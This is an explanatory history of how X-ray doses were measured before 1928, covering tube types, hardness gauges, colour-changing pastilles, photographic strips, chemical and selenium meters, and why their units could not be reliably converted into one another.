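# Measuring X-rays before the roentgen: skin reddening, colour pastilles, ionization chambers and the 1928 unit

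## What early X-ray users had to measure, and why it was hard

X-rays are the same kind of radiation as light but have a far shorter wavelength, which lets them pass through flesh and knock electrons out of atoms in their path. The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them late in 1895. Within months doctors were using them to photograph bones, and soon after to treat skin diseases and cancer. For about three decades they had no agreed unit for how much radiation a patient received. Clinics judged the dose by reddened skin, salts that changed colour, blackened photographic paper, or the settings of the machine.

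The roentgen (r) became the agreed unit in 1928. One roentgen is the amount of X-rays that frees a fixed electric charge in a cubic centimetre of air. It corresponds to about 0.0088 gray in air. The gray is the modern unit of absorbed energy, equal to one joule per kilogram.

### Why the dose mattered

The first sign of harm appeared in the skin. A writer in *The Hospital. Nursing Section* recalled that patients who had many exposures, and people who worked with the rays, developed chronic skin inflammation. Doctors then reasoned that rays able to irritate healthy skin might also improve diseased skin, and trials supported this.

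Treatment therefore meant deliberately causing a limited injury. With ringworm of the scalp, the doctor wanted the infected hair to fall out and later grow back, so the dose had to be high enough to remove the hair without burning the child. Kemerink, Kütterer and colleagues (2019), in *The skin dose of pelvic radiographs since 1896*, put the hair-loss dose at about 3.9 gray and associate weeping or dying skin with doses above 18 gray, a threshold less than five times as high.

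Taking a picture needed far less radiation. Kemerink and colleagues cite an earlier reconstruction that puts the median skin dose for patients X-rayed in Newcastle between 1899 and 1902 at 0.189 gray, about a twentieth of the hair-loss dose. But some operators still made serious errors, and the medical literature includes a skin cancer that appeared 49 years after a single diagnostic exposure.

Operators fared worse than most patients because they stood near the tube every working day. Lauriston Taylor, the physicist who had led the X-ray group at the National Bureau of Standards, wrote in the bureau's *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981) that hundreds of doctors and technicians were severely injured or killed through their work in the First World War. By the end of the war, he wrote, the profession feared it might have to give up X-rays.

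### Gas tubes and the Coolidge tube

An X-ray tube is a glass bulb with metal electrodes inside and nearly all the air pumped out. A high-voltage machine, in the early years usually an induction coil, drives electrons from the negative electrode (the cathode) into a metal target. When the electrons hit the target, a very small part of their energy becomes X-rays and nearly all the rest becomes heat. *X Rays* (Kaye, 1917), a handbook by the head of the X-ray department at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, quoted an estimate that the rays carry no more than about 1 part in 20,000 of the energy supplied to an ordinary tube.

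Before 1913, X-ray tubes relied on leftover gas for their electrons. A few gas molecules always carried a charge. The voltage pulled the positive ones into the cathode, where they knocked electrons loose, and these electrons charged more molecules on their way to the target. With less gas, current passed less easily, the voltage across the tube rose, and the X-rays became more penetrating, or "harder", while more gas made them less penetrating, or "soft".

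The amount of gas in the tube kept changing. The glass absorbed gas during use, and so did the film of metal that the bombardment tore off the electrodes and spread over the inside of the bulb. Over its working life a tube hardened until the discharge could barely pass. Over minutes it might soften instead, because hot metal parts gave off gas. Operators had crude remedies. One was a small palladium tube sealed into the glass. When the operator heated it with a flame, hydrogen seeped through the metal into the bulb. Kaye warned that palladium let the gas through so readily that a careless user would end up with a bulb too soft to use.

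Operators also had no easy way to find out the gas pressure in a tube. According to ORAU's guide *X-Ray and Gas Discharge Tubes*, they watched the tube's glow in a darkened room. If the glass glowed apple-green with a sharp boundary, the tube was in good order. A blue or purple glow meant it contained too much gas. Most physicians kept several tubes, using the softer ones for treatment and the harder ones for pictures.

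Dosing was difficult because turning up the current could also change the hardness of the X-rays, and the hardness could change during a treatment. Each tube behaved slightly differently, so experience with one was an unreliable guide to using its replacement.

In 1913 William Coolidge, of the General Electric Company, introduced a tube in which a hot tungsten filament supplied the electrons. Hot tungsten gives off electrons without any bombardment, so the tube did not need gas, and Coolidge could pump it down to roughly a hundredth of the usual pressure. The filament's temperature then set the current and the voltage set the hardness, and the operator could change either one alone. The tube could run for hours with no appreciable change in its rays. According to Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, it rapidly replaced the gas tubes, though these survived for years in a few special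 uses.

The Coolidge tube was also much easier to hurt someone with. Gas tubes had protected people a little because they could not take a heavy load for long, and the Coolidge tube removed that protection. According to the National Bureau of Standards history, Coolidge ran the machine at full power in the dining room at a New York dinner held to introduce it, with only an open lead-glass bowl around the tube. His tube made measurements repeatable on a single installation, but the owner still could not compare its output with that of another machine.

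### Quantity and quality

Early X-ray users had to measure two properties of a beam, comparable to the brightness and colour of a lamp. *Quantity* is how much radiation arrives, which they loosely called the dose. *Quality*, or hardness, is how penetrating the radiation is.

Absorption shows why a doctor needs both. If every ray in a beam has the same hardness, each extra layer of material removes the same fraction of what reaches it, so the intensity after a depth $d$ is

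$$I = I_0\, e^{-\lambda d},$$

where $I_0$ is the intensity at the surface and $\lambda$ is the absorption coefficient, large for soft rays and small for hard ones. Kaye gave $\lambda$ for fatty tissue as about 0.7 per centimetre for medium rays and 0.4 for hard rays. Take two beams of equal intensity at the skin. Five centimetres down, about 3% of the medium beam remains and about 13.5% of the hard one. A tumour at that depth would get more than four times as much from the second beam, although the skin was exposed to the same intensity in both cases. (The sum leaves out scattering and the spreading of the beam, which change the figures but not the point.)

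A beam's quality also affects the measurement of its quantity. A meter responds only to the radiation it absorbs, and hard rays mostly pass through. A detector that absorbs as much as one millimetre of aluminium would stop 45% of an average beam and 26% of a hard one, using typical absorption coefficients from Kaye (6 and 3 per centimetre). If calibrated on the average beam, it would register the hard beam at 57% of its true energy. Kaye thought nearly every method then in use had this bias towards soft rays.

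Physicists wanted to know the energy in the beam, but doctors cared about the energy absorbed in tissue, which also lets hard rays through. A meter could therefore have served the clinic if its absorption had fallen with hardness in the same proportion as the skin's. Water comes close to that, but the heavy elements in photographic plates (silver and bromine) and in the colour-changing pastilles that many doctors used (barium and platinum) do not. Their absorption even jumps at particular hardnesses. For instance, rays just hard enough to excite the characteristic radiation of silver or bromine blacken a plate much more than slightly softer rays do. Kaye cited a comparison from 1914 in which photographic and electrical measurements of X-rays disagreed by 50%. A clinic might correctly learn from experience which reading went with reddened skin at its usual hardness, but the same reading with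 a harder tube meant a different dose.

### Judging hardness

The oldest test was the spark gap. The operator connected two electrodes across the tube's terminals and adjusted the air gap between them until sparks just began to jump. A longer gap meant a higher voltage and so harder rays. But the voltage also depended heavily on the shape and size of the electrodes, so the length of the gap meant little by itself. In figures that Kaye compiled, a ten-centimetre spark takes about 76,000 volts between needle points, 95,000 between balls two centimetres across, and 145,000 between five-centimetre balls. Kaye added that even with identical gaps, two gas tubes would usually give beams of different composition.

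In 1902 the French physicist Louis Benoist made a gauge, or penetrometer, that tested the beam directly. A silver disc 0.11 millimetres thick sat in the middle of a ring of aluminium steps from 1 to 12 millimetres thick. The operator held it in front of a fluorescent screen and looked for the step whose shadow matched that of the silver. As rays get harder, aluminium becomes much more transparent but silver changes much less, so the match moves to a thicker step. The number of the matching step gave the beam's hardness. Kaye recommended Benoist 4 to 5 for treatment and 6 for general radiography.

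Benoist's gauge was simple and popular, and it had the advantage of responding to the whole beam, whereas the spark gap responded only to the voltage. But its scale was crude. Benoist had assumed that silver was almost equally transparent to all X-rays, which Kaye showed to be wrong. The steps were also very unequal. Absorption in aluminium fell by more than half between Benoist 2 and 3, but by only a third between 8 and 10. Rival gauges added to the confusion, since Arthur Wehnelt's gave numbers 50% higher for the same rays.

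The half-value layer was a better idea, and it has lasted. Theophil Christen, who published a monograph on X-ray dosage in 1913, proposed to state hardness as the thickness of water that cuts a beam's intensity in half. For a uniform beam this follows from the absorption law:

$$D_{1/2} = \frac{0.69}{\lambda}.$$

For fatty tissue, the two coefficients above give 1 centimetre for medium rays and 1.7 centimetres for hard rays. Christen's instrument had a stepped wedge of bakelite, used as a substitute for water, beside a metal plate with holes over exactly half its area. The plate let through half the beam whatever its hardness, and the user looked for the step that let through the same amount.

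But real beams mix hard and soft rays. The first layer filters out the soft ones, so the remaining beam is harder and needs a thicker layer to halve it again. Two different mixtures can therefore have the same half-value layer. Still, the measure gave hardness in centimetres of a common substance, and anyone could check it. Radiographers seem to have taken little notice. Kemerink and colleagues searched the literature in three languages and found almost no half-value figures for actual radiographs of the period.

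### Dosing from the machine's settings

Many users measured no radiation at all. They noted the current through the tube, the time, the distance and some indication of voltage, and repeated whatever had worked before. The physics behind this is sound. At a fixed voltage the output is proportional to the current, so current multiplied by time (milliampere-seconds) gives the relative quantity. Distance enters through the inverse-square law: the rays spread out from the target, and at twice the distance the same radiation covers four times the area. Voltage enters roughly as its square. Together,

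$$\text{dose} \approx k\,\frac{i\,t\,V^2}{d^2},$$

with $i$ the current, $t$ the time, $V$ the voltage and $d$ the distance from target to skin. An error of 10% in the voltage changes the dose by about 20%, and so does an error of 10% in the distance.

Published accounts often gave only the distance from the target to the photographic plate, on the far side of the patient. If the plate was 60 centimetres from the target and a centimetre behind the body, the skin of a patient 20 centimetres thick was 39 centimetres from the target. For a patient 25 centimetres thick, the distance was 34 centimetres, and the skin dose was about a third higher at the same settings. Tube current was even harder to determine than distance until 1904, when the French instrument maker Georges Gaiffe introduced a milliampere meter for the tube circuit. Before then, and sometimes after, users recorded the input to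 the low-voltage side of the induction coil instead.

The main difficulty was $k$, which depended on the particular installation. An induction coil needs an interrupter to keep breaking its supply current, and different types wasted very different amounts of power. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that a coil with a mercury interrupter passed on 50% of the electrical power it drew, one with a mechanical interrupter 45%, and one with Wehnelt's electrolytic interrupter, a platinum point in dilute acid, only 17%. A clinic that fed 1,000 watts into its coil might therefore have had 500 watts at the tube with a mercury interrupter, but only 170 watts with Wehnelt's. These percentages are averages, and individual mercury sets could differ from the 50% by about 20 percentage points either way.

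Measuring the current and voltage at the tube avoids that loss but not a second one, which arises because early machines delivered voltage in pulses. Electrons that cross the tube while the voltage is below its peak produce fewer and softer X-rays, and an ordinary meter doesn't show this because it averages the current. Kemerink and colleagues combined published comparisons with computer simulations to find how much radiation each arrangement produced, relative to a machine with a steady voltage at the same peak and the same average current.

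| High-voltage machine | Tube | Relative X-ray output |
|---|---|---|
| Induction coil | Gas | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| Transformer with mechanical rectifier | Gas | 0.72 ± 0.10 |
| Transformer with mechanical rectifier | Coolidge | 0.56 ± 0.08 |
| Transformer, with the tube or valves rectifying | Coolidge | 0.56 ± 0.08 |
| Induction coil | Coolidge | 0.16 to 0.98 |

A clinic that replaced its gas tube with a Coolidge tube on the same transformer and kept every reading the same would have cut its average output by about a fifth. A Coolidge tube could also easily overload an induction coil, and output then varied sixfold at the same readings, as the last row shows.

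The beam also varied from bulb to bulb. Glass walls ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 millimetres thick, and thicker glass blocked more of the soft rays, as did the metal film in an old tube. Radiation scattered back from the patient's body raised the skin dose by 11 to 17% in pelvic X-rays taken before 1927, so measuring the beam in air, without the patient, underestimated it.

Settings were still useful for estimating the dose if all of them were known. Kemerink and colleagues compared doses calculated from settings with measured doses for 32 exposures made between 1927 and 1957, and the ratio averaged 0.97 with a spread of 0.21. The agreement was good, but it depended on modern software, later and steadier equipment, and fuller records. For two typical exposures from 1904 and 1905, they estimated the uncertainty at 63% and 48%. The doses patients received in those decades varied by more than that.

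Settings written down at the start of a treatment also could not show how the machine's output changed during it. In a discussion printed in the journal *Radiology* in March 1926 and reproduced in the National Bureau of Standards history, a committee of American radiologists and physicists asked for hardness to be stated along with quantity. Kegerreis, a speaker from Chicago, saw no use in calibrating a machine to the third figure when its output could change a great deal during one treatment. He wanted every doctor to have an instrument that showed the output throughout the treatment.

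## Colour-changing pastilles and other chemical meters

A substance that changes steadily as it absorbs X-rays records the total dose. If the current through the tube drops halfway through a treatment, the substance changes more slowly and the doctor waits longer. Between 1902 and 1907, doctors in Vienna, Paris and Lyon built several meters on this idea, using salts that changed colour, photographic paper, and liquids that darkened or went cloudy.

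Doctors needed such meters because the effect on the patient appeared too late to guide the treatment. *Treatment of Ringworm of the Scalp by Means of the X-Rays* (1908), an unsigned article in the London weekly *The Hospital*, reported that the hair fell out 14 to 18 days after exposure. Too small a dose failed to remove the hair, while too large a dose caused inflammation and permanent baldness.

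### Holzknecht's chromoradiometer

In 1894 the physicist Eugen Goldstein reported that certain salts take on a colour under cathode rays, the streams of electrons inside a discharge tube. Guido Holzknecht, a Viennese doctor, found that X-rays colour salts too, and that the colour depends heavily on how they are prepared. Pure sodium sulphate did not change and pure sodium chloride turned a faint yellow, but the two melted together turned violet-pink. In August 1902 he published a description of the chromoradiometer, an instrument that used a salt of this kind.

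The meter used a small block of salt in a transparent binder. The doctor laid it on the lead sheet that protected the healthy skin around the diseased patch, in the same beam as the patch. The rays turned the block green. From time to time the doctor held it against a scale of fixed tints, and ended the treatment when its colour matched the tint with the prescribed number. Holzknecht stressed that the tube's strength and distance could vary, since a weak or distant tube only made the treatment longer.

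Holzknecht's scale was in units of H, named after him. One H was a third of the amount of X-rays that causes a slight reaction on the skin of the face, though doctors disagreed about what counted as a slight reaction. Holzknecht prescribed 5 H for inflamed skin on an adult's trunk.

He was fairly open about the scale's weaknesses when he presented it in Vienna that October. The colour deepened quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so near the top of the scale the eye could distinguish only steps of 4 H. Below 4 H the reference tints did not quite match the shade of some blocks. Readings were best between 4 and 12 H, but the dose that defined the unit was below that range, where the match was poor.

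Robert Kienböck, who worked in the same institute, described a worse fault. The green went on deepening for several minutes after the tube was switched off, and for about half an hour if the irradiation had been strong. The reading could double, for example from 5 H at the end of a treatment to 10 H thirty minutes later, so the doctor had to read the block at once. Pausing a treatment was also risky, because the block grew greener while the patient received no X-rays, and a doctor who then continued to the prescribed tint would stop too soon.

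Daylight bleached the colour, so a doctor who spread a treatment over several days couldn't use one block to track the total dose. Some users let their blocks bleach completely and used them again, but Kienböck thought the reused blocks were less reliable.

Holzknecht never published the recipe for the chromoradiometer's blocks. A French analysis of 1906 found 99.77% potassium sulphate, but later books name potassium chloride and sodium carbonate. Holzknecht reported in 1910 that the blocks had been too difficult to manufacture, and the chromoradiometer left the market after less than eight years. The unit H outlasted the instrument because makers of other meters kept quoting their scales in it.

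### The Sabouraud-Noiré pastille

In 1904 the French doctors Raymond Sabouraud and Henri Noiré cut small discs, or pastilles, from a fluorescent screen coated with barium platinocyanide, the salt whose glow had first drawn Röntgen's attention to X-rays. The French scientist Paul Villard had reported in 1898 that X-rays also change the salt's colour, which people at the time attributed to loss of water from the crystals. The pastilles start bright green and turn yellow, then orange or brown.

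Sabouraud and Noiré supplied two colours for comparison. Tint A was the colour of an unexposed pastille. Tint B was a patch of watercolour on a card, which they had mixed to match a pastille at the end of a successful ringworm treatment, meaning one that removed all the hair from an area of scalp without inflammation, reddening or permanent baldness. The pastille therefore indicated only one dose, that of tint B, which they equated with 5 H. *Dermatology* (1905), a review in *The Hospital*, gave British readers the same equivalence.

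In the procedure described in the 1908 article on ringworm, the doctor cut the child's hair short and enclosed the tube in a shield that blocked the rays except at one opening. A lead-glass cylinder fitted over the opening, and the child's head rested against its far end, which kept the scalp seven inches from the source of the rays. The pastille sat midway between the source and the scalp. The exposure lasted until the pastille matched the standard yellow, usually 15 to 20 minutes.

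If the ringworm had spread over the whole head, the doctor marked out eight to ten areas and treated each in turn, which took two and a half to four hours. The areas had to meet without overlapping, because any skin in two of them received a double dose.

Kemerink and colleagues use a hair-loss dose of about 3.9 gray, a figure based on an evaluation of the pastille in roentgens that Kaye and his colleague Binks published in 1929. If tint B really equalled 5 H, 1 H was about 0.8 gray at the skin. These conversions assume that the pastille was in the right place and the right light, and that the rays were of the usual hardness.

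### The half-distance rule

By the inverse-square law, a pastille halfway between the source and the skin receives four times as much radiation as the skin. This position gives a strong colour change for a dose that the scalp can tolerate, but it makes the treatment depend on exactly where the pastille sits.

Let $s$ be the distance from the source to the skin and $p$ the distance from the source to the pastille. The doctor always stops when the pastille has received the same amount, the amount that produces tint B. The skin has then received $p^2/s^2$ times that amount. With the pastille at half distance this is one quarter, which is the intended dose. With the pastille anywhere else,

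$$\frac{\text{dose to the skin}}{\text{intended dose}} = \frac{p^2/s^2}{1/4} = \frac{4p^2}{s^2}.$$

If the skin is 15 centimetres from the source, the pastille belongs at 7.5 centimetres. If the holder slips and the pastille sits at 8.5 centimetres, it collects radiation more slowly and takes longer to reach tint B, while the skin still receives the full rate. The skin then gets $(8.5/7.5)^2 = 1.28$ times the intended dose, even though the final colour match is perfect. With the pastille at 6.5 centimetres, the skin would get 25% too little. A slip of even one millimetre changes the dose by nearly 3%.

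Users knew that distance mattered. Swanson (1915), in *Technique of X-Ray in Dermatology*, told doctors in Georgia to fix the pastille at exactly 7.5 centimetres, and blamed most burns on neglect of the inverse-square law. But he misapplied the law himself, writing that moving the tube from twelve inches to three makes the rays 256 times as strong, when the correct figure is 16.

Hans Meyer, a doctor in Kiel, used this effect to vary the dose. He exposed every pastille until it reached tint B, but placed it nearer to the tube or further away. With the skin 15 centimetres from the tube, the formula gives half the usual dose for a pastille at 5.3 centimetres and one and a half times the usual dose for one at 9.2 centimetres.

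Heat from the tube was another problem. X-ray bulbs could be 15 centimetres across, and if the target was in the middle, a pastille 7.5 centimetres from it touched the glass, which became hot in use. Hans Erwin Schmidt, a German doctor who defended the pastille for years, reported that it changed colour more slowly when warm, which would have lengthened the exposure and raised the dose. Schmidt denied that damp mattered, but his evidence was rather odd. He had soaked pastilles in water for 24 hours until most of the green layer came off, and found that the spot left in the middle still reached tint B on time.

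### Matching the colour

The reference colour was paint on cardboard, while the pastille was a layer of crystals that glowed faintly in any light containing blue. Their colours therefore shifted differently when the light in the room changed. Sabouraud and Noiré told doctors to compare the two in daylight, probably because they thought it the most constant light available. But daylight also bleached the pastille, so they had doctors keep it under black paper during the exposure and read it quickly afterwards.

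The colour of daylight also varied with weather, season and place, so two clinics with identical tubes, pastilles and cards could give different doses. Th. Nogier explained in 1913 that daylight contains less blue on rainy and foggy days, in winter and in northern countries, which makes the pastille look darker than it should. The doctor thinks it has reached tint B, stops too early and underdoses. In summer sunshine, in the mountains and in hot countries, daylight contains more blue, so the pastille looks greener and the doctor overdoses.

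A standard lamp was the obvious remedy. In 1913 R. Krüger, of the skin clinic in Kiel, proposed a 50-candle bulb behind blue glass of fixed thickness and colour. Schmidt supported the proposal until he tried such a lamp and found that a pastille that had reached tint B in daylight still looked green under it. This was a poor reason to withdraw his support, because the lamp did not have to match daylight as long as its light was constant and a reference colour was set for it.

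Swanson, however, told his readers to compare pastilles with tint B by artificial light. Ordinary electric lamps give little blue light. If Nogier was right, a pastille matched tint B after a smaller dose under Swanson's lamp than by daylight in Paris.

In 1910 Holzknecht made the reference from the same material as the pastille, so that any change in the light would alter both in the same way. In his reader, a reference half-disc slid under a red-brown strip that grew steadily darker along its length. The exposed half-disc lay directly against the reference. The doctor moved the slide until the two halves formed an evenly coloured circle, then read the dose from a scale.

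The cards also varied. According to *The Simplification of Colour-Matching* (1914), another article in *The Hospital*, Dudley Corbett of St Thomas's Hospital in London found that matching tint B on some cards gave a dose that would barely remove hair, while on others it gave a nearly dangerous one. When Schmidt asked the French manufacturer about fluctuating results, the firm suggested that the painted tint darkened with age. If so, matching an old card would have required a longer exposure than matching a new one. Schmidt suspected that the pastilles also varied between deliveries.

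### Bordier, Hampson and Corbett

Bordier, a doctor in Lyon, used the same salt but embedded it in collodion, a clear film, and cut it into square pastilles 6.5 millimetres wide with a sticky underside. The doctor stuck the pastille directly to the patient's skin, which avoided errors in setting the half distance. The card had a series of tints, each with a hole in the middle for the pastille to show through, and listed the skin reaction for each tint and how many days the reaction took to appear. The following scale comes from Bordier's own descriptions, ORAU's *Dr. Bordier's Chromoradiomètre (ca. 1911-1920)* and a conversion table supplied with the instrument.

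| Tint | Colour | Effect | Holzknecht units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pale green | Mild reaction without inflammation | 3.5 H |
| 1 | Pale yellowish green | Hair falls out after about 20 days; the most that normal skin can take intact | 5 H |
| 2 | Sulphur yellow | Reddening and swelling, then marked peeling | 7 H |
| 3 | Deep yellow (gamboge) | True dermatitis | 13 H |
| 4 | Chestnut | Ulcers and tissue death | 22 H |

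The dose that causes harmless hair loss is only 2 H below the dose that makes skin swell and peel, and on the card the two differ only as a yellowish green differs from a yellow. A pastille on the skin also receives only a quarter as much radiation as one at half the distance from the tube, so its colour has changed less by the time the doctor has to decide.

Hampson's radiometer, which British doctors used from about 1910, divided the colour change much more finely. ORAU's *Dr. Hampson's Roentgen Radiometer (ca. 1910-1920)* describes a wheel carrying 25 graded tints. The doctor put a half-disc pastille in a window and turned the wheel until the colours matched. Number 16 corresponded to Sabouraud's tint B, but when the pastille was on the skin, a full dose changed its colour by only four divisions. The inverse-square law predicts this factor of four between the two positions, which suggests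 that Hampson's divisions were about equal in dose.

If the doctor misread the wheel by one division, the error was 25% of the dose with the pastille on the skin and about 6% with it at half distance. The colour was easier to read at half distance, but the pastille was harder to position correctly.

Hampson's wheel also let the doctor reuse a pastille without bleaching it first, by subtracting the old reading from the new. A standard treatment added four divisions, so the reading after two treatments would be 8. This method assumed that equal doses always produced equal steps, but comparisons with other meters, published in 1915, suggested that a pastille became less sensitive as its total dose grew. If so, the second patient received a larger dose than the first for the same four divisions.

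Corbett objected that Hampson's wheel worked only by electric light, that its tinted paper got dirty and varied with the pigment, and that some people found the wheel very hard to read. In his own instrument he used coloured glass instead of paper. He tracked the pastille's colour from unexposed up to two full doses with a Lovibond tintometer, which measures a colour by matching it with combinations of standard glasses. Then he checked the glasses against results in ringworm patients and set his own tint B.

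This gave doctors a stated margin of error, which they had lacked. On Corbett's scale, four-fifths of B nearly always removed the hair and one and one-fifth B was the limit of safety, which left room for an error of 20% either side of the full dose. He recommended four-fifths of B for most of the scalp and a full B only for the top of the head. There were separate glasses for daylight and for a frosted eight-candle carbon bulb placed eight inches from the pastille. The doctor compared the colours through an eyepiece that kept out other light. According to *The Hospital*, the error in matching should then never exceed 10%.

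A used pastille never bleached fully back to its original green, so it reached tint B early, by 5 to 10% of the dose. Corbett allowed each pastille three uses, but he had no remedy for a misplaced one. With the skin at 15 centimetres, a pastille only 7 millimetres too far from the tube used up the whole 20% margin, before any error in reading the colour.

### Kienböck's photographic strips

Kienböck presented his quantimeter, which measured the blackening of photographic paper, at the first German X-ray congress in May 1905. He chose a low-sensitivity paper, coated with silver chloride and silver bromide in gelatin, because ordinary paper would have gone completely black at treatment doses. The doctor wrapped a strip of it in black paper and laid it on the skin. After the treatment, the strip went into a standard developer at 18 °C for exactly one minute and then into a fixing bath, and the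 doctor compared its grey with a printed scale running from ¼ to 15.

Kienböck's unit was the x, named after X-rays. He made the scale by exposing photographic paper to a lamp for measured times, reasoning that lamplight and X-rays blacken it in almost the same way. A full dose was 10 x, or 5 H, so 1 x should have been half of 1 H.

Unlike the pastille, the strip left a permanent record, and it could also show the hardness of the rays. The doctor covered half of it with a millimetre of aluminium, which Kienböck took to absorb about as much as a centimetre of flesh. The covered half gave the dose a centimetre below the skin, and the ratio of the two halves gave the hardness. If the open half read 10 x, a reading of 4 x on the covered half meant the rays were soft, and 6 x meant they were hard.

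Kienböck admitted one drawback in print, that the strip could not be read during the treatment because it needed careful development. Others found that the development was a large source of error. The doctor Friedrich Kirstein exposed strips identically and varied only the temperature of the developer.

| Developer temperature | Reading |
|---|---|
| 12 °C | 3 to 4 x |
| 14 °C | 4 x |
| 18 °C | 5 x |
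| 20 °C | 5 to 5½ x |
| 27 °C | More than 10 x |

A darkroom on a hot summer day could double the apparent dose.

Hardness was the other difficulty, because silver and bromine absorb hard and soft X-rays unevenly. Christen, who had proposed the half-value layer, calculated that silver's absorption rose eightfold relative to aluminium's as the rays grew harder. The strips would therefore read far too high in the hard beams that doctors used on deep tumours. He wanted Kienböck's quantimeter eliminated from such work once and for all. Kienböck later wrote that his scale applied mainly to medium-soft rays that delivered 10 x in 20 minutes.

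### Why H and x had no fixed exchange rate

Christen also worked out what the pastille measured. The effect of X-rays on a thin layer is proportional to the energy $F$ that falls on each square centimetre, and inversely proportional to the half-value layer in that material. Write $h_p$ for the half-value layer in barium platinocyanide and $h_s$ for the one in skin. For a pastille lying on the skin, the effects are

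$$\text{effect on pastille} \propto \frac{F}{h_p}, \qquad \text{effect on skin} \propto \frac{F}{h_s}.$$

A doctor who stops at a particular tint fixes $F/h_p$, so the effect on the skin is proportional to $h_p/h_s$. (Half distance adds a factor of a quarter, which changes nothing here.) The same tint means the same effect on the skin only if that ratio stays constant, which it doesn't with barium and platinum. Christen concluded that the pastille was suitable for comparing amounts of radiation only at constant hardness.

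Researchers who tried to measure this error in practice disagreed about its direction. Schmidt wrote in 1910 that the pastille gave the right dose with medium rays, too little with hard rays and too much with soft ones. Ten years later the physicist Walter Friedrich found that, for the same tint, harder rays gave a greater dose to living tissue. Both may have been right for the beams they used, given the jumps in the pastille's absorption.

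A strip and a pastille in the same beam erred by different amounts, so no single conversion between their units could hold in general. Nominally, tint B equalled 5 H and 10 x. But Schmidt complained that when his pastilles showed tint B, Kienböck's strips almost never showed 10 x. They usually showed 20 or 30, and sometimes 50, which he took as evidence that the strips were unreliable. Max Immelmann and Johannes Schütze, who worked in Berlin on an electrical meter, gave two conversions for a full pastille dose, 10 x with soft rays and 25 x with hard, filtered ones.

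### Iodoform and calomel

Leopold Freund, another Viennese doctor and one of the first to treat patients with X-rays, disliked relying on colour changes that nobody could explain. He wanted a reaction whose product he could measure in milligrams. In 1903 the British biochemists William Hardy and Edith Willcock had shown that a solution of iodoform (a compound of carbon, hydrogen and iodine) in chloroform turns purple near radium, because the radiation releases iodine. Freund showed in 1904 that X-rays have the same effect.

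For Freund's method, the doctor dissolved two parts of iodoform in a hundred of chloroform, in the dark, before each session and set a covered tube of the solution beside the skin. Afterwards, the doctor compared its colour with iodine solutions of known strength to estimate how much iodine the X-rays had freed. Freund gave the smallest useful treatment dose as 0.59 milligrams of iodine freed in 5 cubic centimetres of solution. In principle, anyone with pure chemicals and a balance could reproduce this standard, unlike Holzknecht's secret salt or Sabouraud's painted card.

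Bordier and a colleague, Joseph Galimard, tried to do better by titration, adding a second chemical drop by drop until it had used up all the iodine. The result was too high because light kept freeing iodine while they worked. They returned to matching colours, using twelve sealed tubes as a scale.

In 1923, Richard Glocker and his colleagues reported that X-rays only start the reaction, which then continues without them and produces most of the iodine. In weakly irradiated flasks, the colour did not appear until some minutes after the exposure. This was the method's main flaw, because Freund had based it on the belief that the iodine was proportional to the length of the exposure. The milligrams of iodine he measured were reproducible but did not indicate the dose.

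Gottwald Schwarz, also in Vienna, tried a liquid that goes cloudy. In 1907 he presented a mixture of mercuric chloride and ammonium oxalate, which photographic chemists already knew to be sensitive to light. Under X-rays it reacts as follows:

$$2\,\mathrm{HgCl_2} + (\mathrm{NH_4})_2\mathrm{C_2O_4} \rightarrow \mathrm{Hg_2Cl_2} + 2\,\mathrm{CO_2} + 2\,\mathrm{NH_4Cl}.$$

The first product, calomel, does not dissolve in water and appears as a white cloud. The doctor filled a small glass tube with the mixture to a height of 4 centimetres and fixed it at half distance. Every five minutes the doctor stopped the treatment, took the tube out, turned it over and compared it with three standard degrees of cloudiness. The doctor had to start a fresh tube for a dose beyond the third degree.

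Schwarz's unit, the Kalom, shows how unreliable conversions between these units were. In 1907 he defined it as the amount of X-rays that brought the liquid to the first degree of cloudiness, and put it at about 1½ H. In 1912 he redefined it as a third of the dose that makes the hair fall out, and put it at about ¾ H on the scale Holzknecht had by then made for the pastille. A doctor who read both papers would have seen that the Kalom's value in H had halved, but could not have told from the names which unit had changed.

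Schwarz later conceded that judging cloudiness by eye was bound to produce considerable errors. During the First World War he and Hugo Sirk designed an instrument to measure the light reflected by the calomel, but they seem never to have published the full description they had promised.

### Meters that measured the rate

Other inventors measured the rate at which radiation arrived, and the doctor multiplied it by the exposure time. Doctors again had to assume that the tube's output would stay constant throughout the exposure, which chemical meters had made unnecessary.

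Alban Köhler, a doctor in Wiesbaden, had a thermometer built into an X-ray tube in about 1905. He ignored the first five minutes, measured the temperature rise over the next five, and looked up the total exposure time in a table. A rise of 5 °C meant 45 minutes and a rise of 10.5 °C meant 15. The heat came mainly from the target and hardly at all from the X-rays, so Köhler was measuring how much power the tube was using. He had tested the times on his own skin and on patients, and reported two years of correct results. A thermometer was easier to read than the tint of a pastille. But Christen noted that the table held only for a limited range of hardness, and that an error of one centimetre in the distance from glass to skin changed the dose by about 10%.

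In France some doctors measured the glow of a barium platinocyanide screen instead of its change of colour. Hyacinthe Guilleminot compared this glow with the glow that a specified radium source produced from two centimetres away. His unit, the M, was the effect of that source in one minute, and he set 125 M equal to 1 H. His reference was at least a physical object, but few doctors outside France took up the method.

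The most successful of these meters used selenium, which conducts electricity better in light and, as the Dutch physicist Hermann Haga found in 1896, under X-rays. Robert Fürstenau patented his intensimeter in 1913. A selenium cell in a small case, on a long cable, formed one arm of a bridge circuit, in which a change in one resistance drives a current through a meter. Before treatment the doctor put the cell where the patient's skin would be, switched on the tube and waited for the needle to settle. The meter read in F (for Fürstenau) per minute. Immelmann and Schütze, who described the instrument in print, took 1 x as about 6 F. With hard rays a full dose was 150 F, so at 10 F per minute the patient needed 15 minutes.

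The doctor could read a number from a dial instead of judging colours, but the cell responded with a delay, and each exposure altered that delay for the next one. Its resistance could also rise to several times the original value within weeks. Robert Mayer measured this "fatigue" over a series of exposures and found that each additional 600 F-seconds multiplied the correction by 1.2. He therefore thought that users could easily correct their readings. The physicist Richard Grann was less hopeful, since the resistance also depended on temperature, moisture and the cell's earlier exposure to light. The intensimeter was fairly popular for a time but was out of use by 1930.

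Put side by side, the published equivalents for a single hair-loss dose look like this:

| Meter | Reading |
|---|---|
| Holzknecht's chromoradiometer | 5 H |
| Sabouraud-Noiré pastille, at half distance | Tint B |
| Bordier's pastille, on the skin | Tint 1 |
| Hampson's wheel | 4 divisions on the skin, 16 at half distance |
| Kienböck's strip | 10 x with soft rays, 25 x with hard filtered rays |
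| Schwarz's calomel tube (1912 definition) | 3 Kalom |
| Guilleminot's screen | 625 M, from his ratio to H |
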